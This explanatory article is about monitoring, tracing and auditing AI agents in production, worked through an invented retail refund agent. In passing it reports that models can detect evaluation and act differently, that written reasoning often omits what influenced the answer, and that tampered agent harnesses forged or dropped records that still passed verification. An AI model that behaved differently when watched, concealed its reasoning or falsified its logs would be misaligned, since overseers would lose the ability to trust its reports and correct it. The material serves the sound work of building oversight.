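# AI agents in production: monitoring, evidence of behaviour and the staged relaxation of controls

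## From a record of good behaviour to fewer controls

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, which are functions that read or change other computer systems. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three parts of an agent: the model, the tools and written instructions. Ordinary software runs these in a loop. On each turn, the model picks a tool and receives the result. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, an error occurs or the run reaches its limit of turns. An agent is in production when people use it for real work and its actions have real effects, such as moving money or deleting a row from a database.

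Organisations usually place controls on a new agent. A control is any measure that limits, checks or can reverse what the agent does, such as a spending cap, a narrow set of permissions or an employee who must approve each action. OpenAI advises human oversight of irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", but does not say how to measure that confidence. It is harder than the advice suggests to decide how much evidence, and what kind, would justify ending that oversight.

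Most deployed agents still seem to be closely supervised. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and analysed survey answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Of the systems with an answer, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied on people to check the outputs. Some teams let the agent recommend an action but had an engineer carry it out. The sample over-represents the researchers' own professional networks, and they warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence.

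In an invented example, a retailer's agent handles 1,000 customer requests a day. It answers 700 questions about orders, pays 250 refunds of up to $100 each and deletes 50 customer accounts. Nobody can undo a deletion. An employee approves every refund and deletion before it takes effect, which comes to 300 decisions a day. Answers, refunds and deletions are three action classes, meaning groups of actions similar enough in kind and potential harm for one control to cover the whole group. Once the retailer has a clean record, meaning a run of cases in which no one found a serious failure, it wants to drop the approval step.

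### Why tests before release do not settle it

The retailer could have tested the agent on thousands of practice requests before any customer used it. One problem with such tests is that the same request can produce different results on different days. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran every task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Where the provider allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. Results still varied, for reasons such as the load on the provider's servers.

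Their measure of consistency is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three out of five. No model did well on this measure, and overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of rising accuracy.

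A single test run can't distinguish a reliable success from a lucky one. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one agent attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time. The amount of instability was also hard to measure. Results varied on 25.3% of the tasks in that campaign, but on 46.0% in another that used 50 of the same tasks and the same configuration.

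Some of the variation comes from the request. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer and found that reliability depended both on how people specified the task and on how the agent's behaviour varied between runs. A customer who writes "cancel it" may mean the order or the account. The retailer cannot remove that ambiguity with more testing, but it can let the agent ask the customer which one they mean.

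The simulated customers used in tests also differ from real ones. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents, a second language model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people who played the same role on 165 retail and airline tasks. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their details at the start, and they changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulators than with people. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7.

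Simulation can understate an agent's success rate as well as overstate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of the retail tasks to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded in 39.0% of runs with US participants. On tasks where it had failed every simulated run, it succeeded in 30.8% of runs with them. Part of that second gap may be chance, since tasks chosen because the agent failed them five times out of five would probably go somewhat better on a sixth try with anyone. The success rate was also higher for speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so these rates are out of date. A retailer relying on the simulation would have had a poor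 estimate of the agent's real success rate, and a worse one for some customers than for others.

Testing also misses tasks and tools that no tester thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and that broad testing of long runs costs more than most deployers can afford. However, when Rabanser and colleagues injected tool failures and changed data formats, most models coped. Many did worse when the same instruction was reworded, and customers often phrase the same request in different ways.

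On 26 simulated airline-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model tested. The newest models committed far fewer violations than older ones, and severe violations were rare. Tests like these can rule out a bad agent, but the retailer still needs evidence from live use for an agent that passes.

### Logging, observability, monitoring, evaluation and audit

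People use these five words loosely, but the differences matter when someone wants to rely on the evidence. Logging means recording events as they happen. The retailer's software, for example, logs the time, order number and amount of each refund. Observability is how well someone can work out what happened inside a system from its records, such as whether the agent looked up the delivery date before it proposed an $80 refund. A system can log a great deal and still have poor observability if the entries for one request are scattered across five databases with nothing to connect them. A trace, which is the ordered record of one run, connects them.

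Monitoring means examining an agent's runs for unwanted behaviour. A person, a rule or another model can do this. A rule might, for example, flag any customer who receives three refunds in a week. Evaluation measures performance on chosen cases against a stated standard. Staff might run the agent on 200 old requests whose correct outcomes they know, and count the mistakes. In an audit, someone independent of the people who run the system verifies their claims about it. An outside accountant might sample 50 refunds and check that an authorised employee approved each one. The accountant needs an audit trail, which is a record that someone can verify without trusting whoever keeps it.

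Practitioners have not settled this vocabulary. The broadest survey of their difficulties is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025: one for federal agencies, one for outside experts and a larger one for the institute's AI Consortium. The team started with 23 papers and found the rest by following citations and attendees' suggestions. Reviewers then sorted excerpts from the papers and statements from the workshops by theme. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the attendees' statements come from notes.

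They define monitoring as any type of measurement of a system after it enters at least partial operation, which takes in evaluation on live cases too. They divide it into six categories:

| Category | Question |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? |
| Operational | Does it give consistent service across its infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality? |
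| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and directives? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

For the refund agent, paying the wrong amount is a functionality problem, and a customer tricking it into paying is a security problem. An agent can do well in one category and badly in another. A dashboard of response times covers operations but doesn't show whether the refunds were correct.

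Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and common terms are all still immature. Attendees complained that it was often unclear what to monitor, and that they lacked data with known correct answers to check outputs against and agreed thresholds for acting on a deviation. One asked how monitoring differs from an audit. This evidence comes from practitioners' accounts of what they find hard and a literature search that ended in June 2025, and it does not measure how well any monitoring method works. Still, the retailer has no accepted figure for how many good refunds justify removing an approval step, so it has to make its own argument for removing one.

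### The argument in six premises

The retailer's reasoning, spelled out, is that it can remove the employee's approval because:

1. The record shows what the agent did.
2. Failures in the record were noticed.
3. The cases were numerous enough and resemble those to come.
4. The system has not changed since.
5. The agent would behave as well without the control.
6. The remaining risk is acceptable, given what the control costs and prevents.

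All six have to hold, and extra evidence for one doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, a million refunds without a reported error prove little if nobody would have noticed a bad one.

The retailer's payment ledger lists the refunds that were paid but omits those the agent proposed and the employee refused. If the employee catches the agent's mistakes, the agent can look more reliable in the ledger than it is. The retailer therefore needs a record of every refund the agent proposed, along with the employee's decision on each.

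Some errors are also more likely to be noticed than others. A customer will probably complain about receiving $60 too little, but not about receiving $60 too much. If complaints are the only check, overpayments can continue for months while the record looks clean. The operator needs to know the miss rate, which is the share of unwanted actions that a check lets through, and cannot calculate it from complaints alone.

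A reviewer can use statistics to work out how many cases are enough, but needs to know the business to judge whether those cases resemble future ones. For example, a record from the spring contains no Christmas returns, and customers in a newly opened market may phrase requests in ways the agent has rarely encountered.

Even a good record covers only the system that produced it, and that system can change. The provider may replace the model, a manager may rewrite the returns policy, or an engineer may add a tool. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break a working agent. Drift is any change over time in how the whole system behaves, and it can happen even if nobody at the retailer changes anything.

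The fifth premise is the most difficult, because the entire record comes from a period when the employee was reading every refund. Customers who know that a person is checking may attempt less fraud than they would against software alone. The agent's own behaviour may also depend on supervision. Rao and colleagues cite findings that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so these models may behave differently in ordinary use. More months of supervised operation would not resolve either doubt, because they would only add more supervised cases.

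Finally, someone has to take responsibility for deciding what is acceptable. Suppose that one proposed refund in 100 is wrong and that the employee catches four out of five of those. With 250 refunds a day, the approval step stops two bad payments, worth a total of at most $200. If 250 approvals cost more than that in wages and delay, the retailer may reasonably prefer to accept the losses, provided that dishonest customers do not multiply them. But the reliability required also depends on whether a person reviews the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent which succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant when someone reviews its output, but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

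### A separate argument for each action class

Suppose the agent makes three mistakes in a day of 1,000 requests, an error rate of 0.3%. That may well be tolerable if all three were wrong answers about delivery dates. If all three were deletions, 6% of the accounts deleted that day were deleted in error, and the customers cannot get them back. The pooled error rate is the same in both cases. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare and severe failure.

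The premises also hold to different degrees for different classes of action. The retailer collects 1,000 refunds in four days, at 250 a day, but needs twenty days to collect 1,000 deletions. A wrong refund leaves a record in the accounts, whereas a wrong deletion may go unnoticed until the owner next tries to log in, and it may have erased the data that would show whether the request was genuine. If every refund on a given day were wrong, the retailer would lose at most $25,000 and could try to recover some of it, but there is no such limit on the losses from wrong deletions.

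Success in one class of action also doesn't carry over to another. The 700 daily answers make up most of the agent's record, and they show that it can look up an order. They are very little evidence of whether it can resist a plausible story from someone who wants money. OpenAI recommends that developers rate each tool low, medium or high in risk, according to whether it only reads or also writes, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it requires and how much money is at stake. By those criteria, order lookup is low risk and account deletion is high risk. The retailer could reasonably let the agent issue small refunds without approval while the employee still approves every deletion. Each class then moves through its own stages of independence, with its own conditions for each step.

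The retailer could divide the classes further, and treat refunds under $20 separately from those near the $100 limit. The cases within each class would be more alike, so the record would be a better guide to the next case, but each class would have fewer cases. If ten refunds a day exceed $90, a separate class for them would take 100 days to reach the 1,000 cases that refunds as a whole reach in four.

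## Traces: what is recorded of an agent's run

The retailer's first premise is that the record shows what the agent did. The main record of a run is its trace. Engineers used traces to follow requests through web services before applying them to agents. Much of the vocabulary comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for the data software emits about its operation.

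### How a trace is built

A trace consists of spans, each a timed record of one piece of work, such as a model call or a database query. In OpenTelemetry's format, each span has a name, start and end times, a status and its own identifier. It also includes the trace's identifier, which every span in the run shares, and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. The first span, called the root, has no parent.

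These identifiers let software assemble the spans into a tree, even when the spans come from different computers. Each program has to pass the identifiers on to any program it calls. If the retailer's payment service drops the identifiers, its spans appear as a separate trace, and nobody can tell from that trace which conversation led to the payment.

A span also has attributes, which are named fields with values. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* proposes standard names for the fields that matter for agents. An "invoke_agent" span covers the agent's whole run, a "chat" span covers one call to the model, and an "execute_tool" span covers one tool call.

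Suppose that a customer writes to the retailer's agent that an $80 lamp arrived broken. The trace might look like this, with times in seconds from the start of the run:

| Span | Time | Main fields | Question they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. invoke_agent | 0–186 | Agent name and version, conversation identifier | Which version of the agent handled which conversation? |
| 2. chat | 0–2 | Model requested, model that responded, word-fragment (token) counts, reason for stopping | Which model chose the next step? |
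| 3. execute_tool: look up order | 2–3 | Order number; price and delivery date returned | What did the agent check before it proposed a refund? |
| 4. chat | 3–5 | Input messages, proposed tool call | What did the agent propose, and what information did it have? |
| 5. approval | 5–185 | Employee identifier, decision | Who approved the refund, and how long did the decision take? |
| 6. execute_tool: pay refund | 185–186 | Amount and order number; payment reference returned | Did the payment system accept the refund? |

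Span 1 is the root and the parent of the other five. The retailer's software then sends the customer a standard confirmation, so the run needs no further call to the model.

OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model a developer requests and the model that produces the response. A developer may request a general name such as "gpt-4" and receive a response from a particular release such as "gpt-4-0613". With both fields recorded, an engineer can see when the provider has changed the release behind a name. The provider field is less dependable, because many companies offer models through the same programming interface and the recording software may enter the wrong company.

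The retailer added the approval span itself. OpenTelemetry's list of standard operations includes model calls, tool calls and document retrieval, but not a person's decision. Without this span, the trace would show a three-minute gap before the payment and no record of the employee. The omission would matter more for a refused refund, because the trace would stop after the proposal.

Hand-offs between agents add another level to the tree. If the refund agent passes a suspicious case to a fraud-checking agent, the second agent gets an "invoke_agent" span below the refund agent's span, with its own model and tool calls below that. Honeycomb, which sells tracing software, advises that the calling agent record the hand-off and that every agent have its own name in the trace. An investigator can then tell whether the fraud-checking agent approved a bad refund or never received the case.

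### The state of the standard

Software teams already use these conventions, but they are unfinished. In April 2026 OpenTelemetry's site marked the agent spans, and almost every field on them, as "Development", its label for work that is not yet stable. A notice on the site (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*) now directs readers to a separate repository. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the move took place in June 2026, the new repository still carries the Development label, and it had no official release as of August 21. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells software that exports these traces, but the company has little reason to understate the standard's maturity.

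The names have also changed often. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in each of five consecutive releases, from version 1.37 to 1.41. One change replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". A search that uses an outdated name can fail silently and make an agent's record look clean. If the retailer's weekly report counts failed refunds by an old field name, an upgrade could reduce the count to zero even though the agent has not improved.

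Telemetry support also varies between products. Of the three coding assistants described in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, VS Code Copilot emits full traces, OpenAI's Codex exports log events and metrics, and Claude Code exports log events and metrics, with traces still in beta. An organisation that runs all three may be able to answer a question about one assistant but not about the others.

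### What a trace leaves out

The retailer can fix the first omission by changing its tracing settings. By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the text of the conversation, the instructions to the model, and the arguments and results of tool calls, because these may contain sensitive data. With the default settings, the sixth span in the example would show when the refund tool ran, that it took one second and that it returned no error, but not the $80 or the order number.

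Even a trace with all of this content does not show whether the customer was owed the money. A span's status records whether the software failed, so a timeout or a rejected login counts as an error but a payment to the wrong person does not. A refund for a lamp that arrived broken and a refund for one that the customer broke on purpose could leave identical traces. The evidence that distinguishes them is in photographs, the warehouse's inspection of the returned item or the customer's history of claims, and some of it arrives weeks later.

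OpenTelemetry's list of fields, *Gen AI*, includes fields for recording such judgements: an evaluation's name, score, label and explanation. Someone still has to make the evaluation. The retailer could have the warehouse inspect each returned item and use the order number to find the matching trace and label it "owed" or "not owed". Refunds where the customer keeps the item would need some other check.

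An agent can also act outside the trace, because tracing software records only the calls it has been set up to record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* notes that applications often run tools directly, and encourages developers to add spans by hand for any calls that automatic recording misses. If an engineer gives the refund agent a new tool that issues store vouchers but forgets to add the span, the agent can give away money without the trace showing it. Its refund record may even improve, because customers with vouchers stop asking for refunds. A general-purpose tool causes a similar problem. If the agent can run commands on a server, the span may record the command but not everything the command changed.

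Whole agents can also be missing from the record. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that engineering teams put into production without the knowledge of the people responsible for compliance. It proposes scanning data from tracing platforms to find them. Such a scan would find an undeclared agent that sends its traces to a platform the organisation already uses, but not one that sends no traces.

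A better way to find missing actions is to compare the traces with records from the systems that the agent affects. The retailer can compare its payment ledger with its traces every night. If the agent's account paid 253 refunds and the traces contain 250, either three payments took an unrecorded route or three traces were lost. The same comparison works for deletions if the customer database logs them. The agent needs its own login, since otherwise the retailer cannot tell its actions from those of the staff. The comparison can also reveal that someone altered one of the records, unless they changed the other to match.

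### What caused the decision

A trace gives the order of events. In the example, the agent looked up the delivery date and then proposed the refund. This suggests that it used the date, but it might have proposed the same refund whatever the date was. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (Moshkovich and Zeltyn, 2025), a survey and proposal from IBM Research, found that few existing tools effectively capture the causal links between an agent's decisions, the behaviour of its tools and the failures that follow.

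The retailer can test a suspected cause by running the case again with one thing changed. An engineer could replay the request in a test environment twenty times with the real delivery date and twenty times with a date outside the returns period. If the agent proposes a refund about equally often in both sets, the date probably made little difference. One run of each would not be enough, because agents give varying results on identical requests. The engineer needs the exact messages, instructions, tool descriptions and tool results from the original run, so this kind of test isn't possible if the trace omits that content.

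Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a provider may return this text or a summary of it. The trace may then include a passage about the lamp arriving broken and the policy allowing a refund within 30 days, but that passage does not necessarily give the reason for the refund.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how far a model's written reasoning can be trusted in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The hints included a remark that a professor favoured the answer and hidden data that contained it. They then selected the cases in which a model chose the hinted answer only when given the hint. In those cases the hint had very probably changed the model's answer, so an accurate account of the reasoning would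 have mentioned it.

Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The rates were lower, at 20% and 29%, for hints that involved something improper, such as information the model was not supposed to have. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

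Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The task also differs from an agent's work. A model can take a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything about it, but it may be unable to do a calculation with several steps unless it writes down the intermediate results. Reasoning about a complicated refund, with a partial return and two discount codes, may therefore be a better guide to the outcome than these percentages suggest. Even so, the study shows that the cause of a decision cannot simply be inferred from the written reasoning. If a customer threatens to post a bad review and the agent pays, the threat may have had an effect even if the reasoning mentions only the returns policy.

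The agent's reasoning text is still worth keeping. If it includes a sentence such as "the photo does not match the product, but a refund will end the conversation", the retailer has found a serious problem and should investigate even if the refund turns out to be correct. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. An engineer can also check factual claims in the text against the rest of the trace. If the text gives the delivery date as September 3 but the order lookup returned August 3, the mismatch is a verifiable error and suggests what to change in a replay.

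Some providers do not supply the reasoning, but OpenTelemetry's list includes a separate field for the number of reasoning tokens. A retailer may therefore know that the model produced 800 tokens of reasoning before a deletion without being able to read them.

### Recording everything or a sample

Full traces take up space partly because a model has no memory between calls. The software usually resends the whole conversation with each call, and a complete trace stores every copy. If every call adds the same amount of text, a run with 5 calls stores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units of input, while a run with 50 calls stores 1,275, or 85 times as much for ten times as many calls.

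The refund agent's runs are short. At 200 kilobytes per trace, 1,000 requests a day would produce 73 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. A company with ten million such requests a day would accumulate 730 terabytes a year and have a much stronger reason to keep only some of its traces.

For the retailer, personal data is the bigger concern. Customers put names, addresses and sometimes medical details into their messages. Bandara and colleagues point out that sending these to an outside tracing company raises the question, under data protection law, of whether the organisation is collecting more than it needs. Deletion requests are especially awkward, because a full trace of a customer's request to delete their account preserves some of the data they wanted removed.

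As a compromise for production systems, OpenTelemetry suggests storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and keeping only references to it in the spans. An engineer investigating slow responses can then use the traces without reading anyone's messages, and a fraud investigator with permission can follow the references. As far as its legal duties to keep logs allow, the retailer could also delete the content after a set period and keep the rest of the trace, but it could then no longer replay the run.

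The other way to reduce both cost and exposure is to keep only a sample of traces. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* argues that a system doesn't need all of its traces for meaningful observation if most requests finish without errors and at acceptable speed. That is reasonable advice for finding a slow database, since a problem that affects 5% of requests will appear many times in a small sample, but it is poor advice for finding rare failures, which a small sample can miss.

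Suppose one refund in 1,000 goes to a fraudster who has found a story that works on the agent. At 250 refunds a day, this happens about 25 times in 100 days. If the retailer keeps a random 1% of traces, the chance that it keeps at least one of the 25 is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. If one deletion in 1,000 is wrong, there are five wrong deletions in the same period, and the chance of keeping at least one is about 5%. In both cases, the sample would most likely contain none of the errors. Keeping 10% of traces raises the chances to 93% and 41%.

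In head sampling, the software decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace, usually by treating the trace's identifier as a random number. In tail sampling, it decides after most or all of the spans have arrived. Honeycomb explains that head sampling is simple but cannot select traces that contain errors, because the software decides before any errors occur. Tail sampling can keep every trace with an error, but that does not ensure that it keeps the trace of the fraudster's refund, which went through without one.

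Tail sampling can also distort the figures. If 14 of the 700 daily answers involve an error, and the software keeps all 14 along with 5% of the other 686, it stores about 48 traces. Errors make up 29% of the stored traces but 2% of the answers. The retailer can correct for this by recording the sampling rate with each trace and counting each randomly kept trace as twenty.

A single rate for the whole agent therefore makes little sense, and the retailer could set a separate rule for each action class:

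| Action class | Runs a day | Full traces kept a day | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 700 | 35 (a random 5%) | Errors are cheap, and common ones will show up in the sample |
| Refunds | 250 | 250 | Fraud may be rare, and each payment needs a match in the ledger |
| Deletions | 50 | 50 | One failure is serious, and the trace may be the only evidence left |

These rules keep 335 full traces out of 1,000, including every refund and deletion. The software has to use tail sampling to apply them, because nobody knows at the start of a conversation whether it will end in an answer or a deletion. It should also select traces by the action the agent proposed, so that refunds the employee refused stay in the record.

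The software still discards 95% of the runs in which the agent wrongly tells a customer that no refund is due, because the agent proposes no payment and the software files the run under answers. The retailer could keep some of these runs by assigning every conversation in which the customer asked for money back to the refund class, whatever the agent did next.

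## Audit trails: records that an outsider can trust

An audit trail has to convince someone who does not take the word of the people running the agent. The retailer's engineers use traces to find out why a run went wrong, and they have little reason to doubt their own software. But an outside accountant who wants to confirm that an employee approved every refund has to consider that the people who run the agent also store its traces and may want to drop the approval step.

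Four properties distinguish an audit trail from a trace kept for debugging:

| Property | The accountant's question | Why an ordinary trace may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Has anyone altered an entry? | An engineer with access to the database can edit it |
| Completeness | Is any action missing? | Sampling and unrecorded tools leave gaps |
| Attribution | Which agent and version acted, for whom and on whose authority? | The trace may omit the approver or the policy in force |
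| Independence | Did someone other than the party under examination write the record? | The agent's own software writes the trace |

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditable Agents* that only two of the approaches they surveyed made it possible to detect changes to a record, although that part of the problem has a well-known solution.

### A hash chain with three entries

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and with a good method, such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so its own hash depends on everything earlier in the log.

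Real hashes are too long to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy rule: multiply the previous hash by 7, add the refund in dollars and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from an agreed value of 100.

| Entry | Refund | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | 100 | 7 × 100 + 80 = 780 | 780 |
| 2 | $95 | 780 | 7 × 780 + 95 = 5,555 | 555 |
| 3 | $30 | 555 | 7 × 555 + 30 = 3,915 | 915 |

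Suppose someone changes the second refund to $45 to hide an overpayment. The calculation now gives 5,505, so the hash should be 505, but the log still has 555. If the person also changes that hash to 505, the third entry's hash no longer matches, because 915 was calculated from 555.

Someone who controls the whole log can hide the edit by recalculating the third hash as well. It becomes 565, and all the entries agree again. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for biosecurity screening of AI agents, has this weakness in its own log. It also points out a simpler trick, which is to delete entries from the end of the log. In the example, the first two entries alone form a valid chain that ends in 555.

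The solution is to store the latest hash where the log's keeper can't change it. If the retailer sends its accountant the latest hash, here 915, and the number of entries every night, neither the rewritten chain nor the shortened one will match the accountant's record. Without such a deposit, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes, others must still trust an operator that keeps the log on its own systems.

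A deposit protects only the entries made before it. With nightly deposits, a dishonest keeper has up to a day to rewrite new entries, which could include records of 250 refunds worth up to $25,000 and 50 deletions. More frequent deposits shorten that period, but they don't ensure that an entry was true when it was written. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, note that once an attacker controls the computer that runs the agent, the chain protects earlier entries but can't ensure that new ones are true.

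They also compare places to deposit the hash. For a company's internal audits, storage that can't be overwritten is enough. For parties that already agree on an auditor, a timestamping service or a public append-only log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. A public blockchain is worthwhile when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. The retailer and its accountant have agreed on someone, so they don't need a blockchain.

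To check one disputed refund against a simple chain, the accountant would need the rest of the log. A Merkle tree avoids this. Software hashes every entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, remains. The retailer deposits the root. To prove that a refund belongs to a day's log of 250 entries, the retailer hands over that entry and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, which makes eight hashes because eight doublings reach 256. The accountant hashes the entry, combines the result with each neighbouring hash in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the deposited root, without seeing any other customer's record.

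Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs a proof of about 20 hashes. Certificate Transparency, the public log of the certificates that identify secure websites, uses the same structure. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design by Crosby and Wallach in which the proof takes 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

### What a perfect chain can miss

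If the agent pays 250 refunds and its software logs 249, the chain of 249 entries is still intact. The deposited hash also matches, because it covers only the entries the software wrote.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. In the retailer's case, suppose the agent's log is identical on two days. On the first day, an employee approved every refund. On the second, the agent also paid a refund without approval, and its software left that refund out of the log. Any check that uses only this log must give the same result on both days, so it cannot reliably confirm that every refund had approval. Signatures and deposited hashes don't help, because they are also the same on both days.

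In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the harness of the coding agent aider falsify its record. A harness is the software that carries out a model's tool calls and records the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Records can also have gaps without sabotage. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model again, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and one similar fault, 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5 had incomplete records. The rejected calls never ran, but the retailer needs a record of attempts as well as payments.

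Most of the other products did better. Across 365 records that nobody had altered, the comparison found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. A reader could not have picked out those 33 by reading the logs alone. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, one language model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. Reading a log more carefully is therefore a poor substitute for comparing it with other evidence.

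### Reconciling the agent's log with the payment ledger

Checking the agent's log against the payment ledger every night can reveal missing refunds, but comparing daily totals is not enough. If the log omits one $80 refund and includes another $80 refund that never happened, both records still show 250 refunds and the same sum. The retailer has to match the entries one by one, checking the ledger against the log to find payments that were not logged and the log against the ledger to find refunds that were never paid.

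| Payment ledger | Agent's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| $80 paid on an order | No entry | The payment took an unrecorded route, the entry was lost, or a person used the agent's login |
| No payment | $80 refund | The payment failed after the software logged it, or the entry is false |
| $180 paid | $80 refund | The payment tool made an error, or someone edited the log |
| $80 paid twice | One $80 refund | The tool ran twice, or the second payment is fraudulent |

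The last mismatch appears only if each log entry can match just one payment. Dai and colleagues' matching rules initially lacked this kind of limit. They gave the rules to a model and asked it to add false material to records without detection. All 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded. The researchers then changed one line so that each genuine item could count only once, and all 50 attempts in the next round failed.

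Their own comparison used a second log, kept outside the harness, that recorded the messages to and from the model and the agent's effects on the computer. In a test where they fixed every rule beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented entries in the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, which allowed only the exceptions they had named in advance, 37 of 115 unaltered records raised a false alarm, mostly for one harmless reason. The retailer should expect similar false alarms at first, for example from refunds that the agent logs just before midnight and the payment system completes just after.

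The tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the percentages may not apply to customer service. Payments are probably easier to match, since each has an amount and an order number.

A log of the model's traffic also covers the refunds the employee refused, which never reach the payment ledger. Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls from 84 of their runs, and every copy matched their log exactly. A retailer whose provider keeps such copies can check its list of proposals against a record the retailer did not write and cannot change.

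Logging only the model's traffic is not enough, though. The researchers built a harness that changed a failed software test into a pass before the result reached either the model or the record. The log of model traffic therefore showed a pass, and only the log of effects on the computer revealed that this was false. In the retailer's case, a faulty payment tool might report $80 to the agent while paying $180. The model's messages and the agent's log would both show $80, and only the ledger would show the real amount.

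Deletions need a different second record. The retailer could compare each night's list of account numbers with the previous night's and check for a logged deletion for every account that has disappeared. Reconciliation cannot detect agent actions that no other system records, such as issuing a voucher code that works without registration. The retailer would have to route those actions through a system that keeps its own log before claiming a complete record.

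The second record must be independent of the people whose work it checks, and how independent depends on who relies on it. The finance department's ledger is independent of the team that runs the agent, which may be enough for the retailer's own decision about approvals. But the ledger is not independent of the retailer, so an outside accountant would also want statements from the bank or card processor.

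### Who acted, and on whose authority

A ledger entry proves that money moved, but it may not show who was responsible. Nian and colleagues describe a chain that can run from a user to an agent, then to an add-on skill, a tool and an outside service. If the refund agent asks a second agent to make a payment, a log that names only the second agent doesn't show where the request came from. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that each log entry identify the requesting agent, the versions of the software and policy in force, the person who approved the action and the request that person saw.

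Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent sends one after a user clicks to confirm it in the chat window. But the firm's policy requires permission from a separate authorisation server, and the server's complete log contains none for that email. The claim is therefore false, although the user may well have meant to send the email. The click would be weak evidence of approval anyway, because the agent's own software recorded it.

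The retailer can avoid this problem by having employees sign in to an approval service that the agent does not control. For an $80 refund, the service would record permission for one payment of $80 on one order, and the payment system would reject anything else. The record would still not show whether the employee had read the request.

If the approval log is complete, one refund without a recorded approval disproves the claim that an employee approved every refund. To confirm the claim, the accountant has to match every refund to an approval. If the retailer has lost the log for an hour, the accountant can't tell whether the refunds from that hour were approved. Zhao and colleagues advise auditors to report such a claim as undecidable, name the missing record and treat its loss as a separate finding.

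### An agent's account of its own work

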